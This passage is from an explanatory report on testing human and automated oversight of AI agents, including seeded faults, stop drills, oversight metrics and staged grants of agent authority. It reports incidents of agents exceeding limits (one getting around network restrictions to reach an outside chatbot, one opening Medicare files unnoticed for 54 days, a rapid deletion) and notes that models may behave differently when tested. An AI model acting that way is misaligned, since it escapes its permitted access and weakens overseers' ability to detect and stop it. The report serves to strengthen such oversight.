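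Staff should know that tests happen, but not when. The results should not affect anyone's pay, or people will put their effort into spotting tests. The on-call engineer needs a number to call before closing the booking site, in case the problem is a test. The organiser should suspend testing during a real incident.

To test an automated check, the team breaks whatever the check is supposed to watch in a copy of the system. For a backup monitor, the team supplies an empty backup file. It then disconnects the monitor to see whether anybody notices the missing result, and runs a slow but healthy job to see whether the monitor tries to repair the job.

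To test a *stopping procedure*, the team starts a harmless agent in a separate cloud account. The agent writes the time to a file every second, queues a job to run ten minutes later, and starts a second agent under another credential. The on-call engineer receives an ordinary alert and has to stop everything. The team measures the time to stop up to the last entry written by either agent or the queued job.

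*From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026) recommends comparing the time it takes to raise an alert and stop the agent with the shortest observed time to harm, under a realistic workload with several agents running at once. If the hotel takes four minutes to stop an agent, it can contain a slow rise in spending but can't prevent a nine-second deletion like PocketOS's.

The layers also need to be tested together. Suppose the agent reviewer misses 30% of faults and the human reviewer misses 40%. If their mistakes are unrelated, 12% of faults get past both, but up to 30% could if they overlook the same things. Pistillo and colleagues therefore propose measuring the share of seeded faults that get past every layer.

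### What a perfect score proves

Suppose the hotel seeds 60 faults and its reviewers catch them all. Reviewers with a true miss rate of 5% would still have a 4.6% chance of catching all 60, since 0.95^60 is about 0.046. The perfect score therefore rules out miss rates above about 5% at 95% confidence, but not lower ones. When reviewers catch every fault, dividing 3 by the number of tests gives a quick estimate of this upper limit.

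| Faults seeded | Highest plausible miss rate if none missed | If one missed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 22% |
| 60 | 5% | 8% |
| 300 | 1% | 1.6% |

These limits apply only to faults like the ones in the test. If the 60 faults consisted of ten each of six kinds, the true miss rate for any one kind, such as weakened login code, could still be as high as 26%.

Automated checks can go through 300 test faults in an afternoon, far faster than people can. If a reviewer reads 50 changes a week and one of them contains a test fault, she would need more than a year to see 60 faults. With ten a week she would finish in six weeks, but a fifth of the changes she read would be tests, which creates a different problem.

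### Why frequent tests flatter people

People are more likely to miss things that rarely appear. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment in which people searching for a target missed 7% of targets when half of the trials contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) explains that this happens mainly because people demand more evidence before they report a target, not because they become worse at recognising one. Earlier studies found the same pattern in radiologists and airport screeners.

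A reviewer who catches 93% of faults in a test week full of them might therefore catch far fewer in an ordinary month. The research concerns visual search, so the exact figures may not apply to code, but there is a hint of a similar effect in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues. People fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so this is weak evidence that alertness fades so quickly.

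The best approach is to seed a few test faults throughout the year. If reviewers cannot distinguish these from real faults, the score reflects how they perform under normal working conditions. Six reviewers who each see one test a week complete 60 in ten weeks, although the combined score can hide one weak reviewer.

Regular tests may also improve detection. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked students to find a rare letter among similar ones. Adding test trials made them better at finding the real targets. But when the target could be a T or an O and every test target was a T, they became no better at finding Os. If the hotel tests only for wrong prices, its reviewers may get better at noticing wrong prices but not login faults.

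Tests are not always the best use of reviewers' time. The study subtitled *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found no evidence that inserting test cases improved sensitivity more than having two people screen. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that bursts of frequent targets also increased false alarms in earlier work, although Becker and colleagues did not find this increase.

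Even well-run tests probably overstate how much people catch, because people behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. Pistillo and colleagues warn that AI models do too.

### Measures and how they mislead

Seeded tests are too infrequent to be the only measure of oversight. Ordinary records provide others, but each can look good for the wrong reason:

| Measure | How it misleads | What to compare it with |
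|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | A high rate can mean good requests or careless approval | The share of seeded bad requests that people refuse |
| Override rate (the share of an agent's proposals that a person rejects or changes) | A reviewer can reject the wrong ones | Whether each override was right |
| Failed releases | The share falls if agents make many trivial releases | The total number of failures, and the harm they did |
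| Time to detect | It leaves out whatever nobody has detected | Seeded incidents, and old logs searched again |
| Time to stop | Practice on a quiet day is easier than a real incident | An unannounced test with several agents running |
| Actions traceable to a person | The name may belong to someone who knew nothing about the action | A conversation with that person |

A target for the override rate would be particularly harmful, because a reviewer could meet it by rejecting good work. *ReplayRCA* (2026), a test of AI models that supervise other agents, avoids this problem by penalizing the supervising model both for letting an agent make a mistake and for interrupting an agent that would have succeeded. A company can judge human overrides in the same way by reviewing a sample a month later.

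If the hotel goes from 5 failures in 100 releases to 6 in 200, the share of failed releases drops from 5% to 3%, but guests experience one more failure.

OpenAI's recent incidents show why the time to detect a problem and the time to stop it should be measured separately. On 20 September 2026, an agent in training got around network restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. The monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for about another two and a half hours. A test that measured only the time until human review would have counted this as a success.

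Detection was much slower in the Medicare case. According to Mediafax, the agent opened the files on 18 June and OpenAI found out on 11 August, 54 days later. An average detection time calculated on 1 August would not have included the case.

Average times can also hide a lack of spare capacity. Pistillo and colleagues give the example of an incident that produces 5,000 alerts at a company where people review about 50 a week, roughly the number that Anthropic reports. At that rate, clearing the backlog would take almost two years. People would presumably work faster in an emergency, but nobody knows how much faster without a practice run.

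To test traceability, the auditor should choose actions from the live system's records and then look for the person responsible for each. A sample from the agents' own log would leave out any action the log had missed, the same flaw as in the healthcare platform's pass rate.

### Widening an agent's authority one step at a time

An agent should gain authority over one kind of action on one system at a time, and only on evidence about that action. Before any test, someone other than the agent's owner sets the pass mark. The agent then records what it would do, while a person who can't see its answers keeps making the decisions. If the agent passes, it may act on a small scale until a set date. Each later step changes only one thing, such as the number of releases or the amount of supervision, so that if results get worse, the company knows why.

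The hotel chain's platform agent currently proposes releases, and Petra, the release manager, approves about 100 a week. The company wants the agent to make low-risk releases itself, meaning changes to text, photographs and page layout. The pipeline classifies each release by the files it changes, so the agent cannot choose the category. Any release that touches prices, payments, logins, shared records or the pipeline's rules does not qualify.

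Petra reviews about 30 releases a week. Over ten weeks, the agent records whether it would "release" or "ask" for each of 300 releases. Petra refuses three, and the agent would have asked about two of those. Three cases are far too few to judge the agent by, so the team builds 60 faulty releases in a copy of the system, and the agent must ask about every one. One has a layout that hides the "cancel booking" button, and another promises a free breakfast nobody agreed to.

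If it does, it might still miss up to 5% of such faults. At 30 releases a week, the agent would handle 1,560 a year. If Petra would refuse 1% of those, or about 16, the agent would release roughly one of them a year. This estimate is rough because three refusals in 300 is a small number and Petra may have missed some faults. The company accepts the risk because a rollback can quickly restore a hidden button, but it should not accept the same result for payments.

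For the first month, the agent may start as many as six low-risk releases a day during working hours, each to 1% of visitors, and Petra must approve any expansion. If that goes well, the agent may expand the releases itself. The permission ends after three months unless somebody renews it.

### Withdrawing authority

The agent should return to proposing releases, without a meeting, after any of these events:

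- It causes serious harm, or would have done if another control had not stopped it.
- Its model, tools or standing instructions change.
- A check that its authority depends on fails or stops running.
- The end date passes.

Anyone on call may withdraw an agent's authority, but only the people who granted it may restore it. If other agents use the same model for similar work, they should lose the same authority until the company knows whether they share the fault.

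Suppose the supplier replaces the agent's model in the second month. The agent goes back to proposing releases that day. The earlier estimate of how many releases contain faults is still useful because it describes the releases, not the model, but the evidence about the agent's decisions is out of date. The team tests the agent again on the 60 faulty releases, with some new ones mixed in, and then compares its answers with Petra's for two weeks.

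After an incident, the team also has to find out which control failed. If the agent released a layout that hid the cancel button, the pipeline may have put the change in the wrong category, or the canary may have measured only completed bookings. The team then turns the failure into a new seeded test. OpenAI went further after the September incident. Mediafax reports that the company will not return the model involved to training and plans a new run with additional testing.

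### An audit in one day

An auditor can complete the following list in a day if the company prepares the test accounts and records beforehand. A written policy does not satisfy any item, because it shows only what the company intended.

| What to establish | What the auditor does | Evidence that satisfies it |
|---|---|---|
| Every agent has an owner | Compares the login system's list of agents with the owners' names | Each agent has its own credential, a current employee who answers for it, and a deputy |
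| Agents cannot reach what they don't need | Tries a staging credential on a harmless production page | The system refuses and records the attempt |
| Agents cannot change the rules | Has a test agent propose a weaker approval gate | The change waits for the rules' owner, and the old gate still applies |
| Nobody can release alone | Picks 20 recent changes from production's records | A second person approved each one, or controls the checks that did |
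| Actions lead to a person | Traces the same 20 changes and speaks to two of the people named | Both can explain what they authorised |
| Approval is informed | Reads ten recent approval requests | Each gives the target, the effect and whether anyone can undo it |
| Backups work | Watches staff restore one on a spare machine | The number of records matches, and the newest is recent enough |
| Checks are running | Compares yesterday's results with the list of checks due | Every check has a result or an alert about its absence |
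| Staff can stop agents | Orders an unannounced stop of the harmless test agent | Every process and queued job ends within the company's time limit |
| Spending has a hard limit | Has the test agent request one machine too many | The system refuses the request |
| Reviewers catch faults | Reads the last quarter's seeded tests | The results give the kinds of fault, the number of tests and misses, and a repair for each miss |
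| Authority follows evidence | Picks the agent with the most power and its last change of model | Test results, an end date, and a record that its authority lapsed until it passed again |

A sample of twenty changes is enough to reveal a common problem but not to rule out a rare one. Even if all twenty are traceable, up to 14% of all changes could still be untraceable. The auditor should choose the sample and the time of the stop test, because a company that knows either in advance can prepare for it.

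If the credential, backup or stop test fails, the agents concerned should lose access to production the same day. The company can fix most other failures by an agreed date, but it should not give any agent more authority until it has fixed them.
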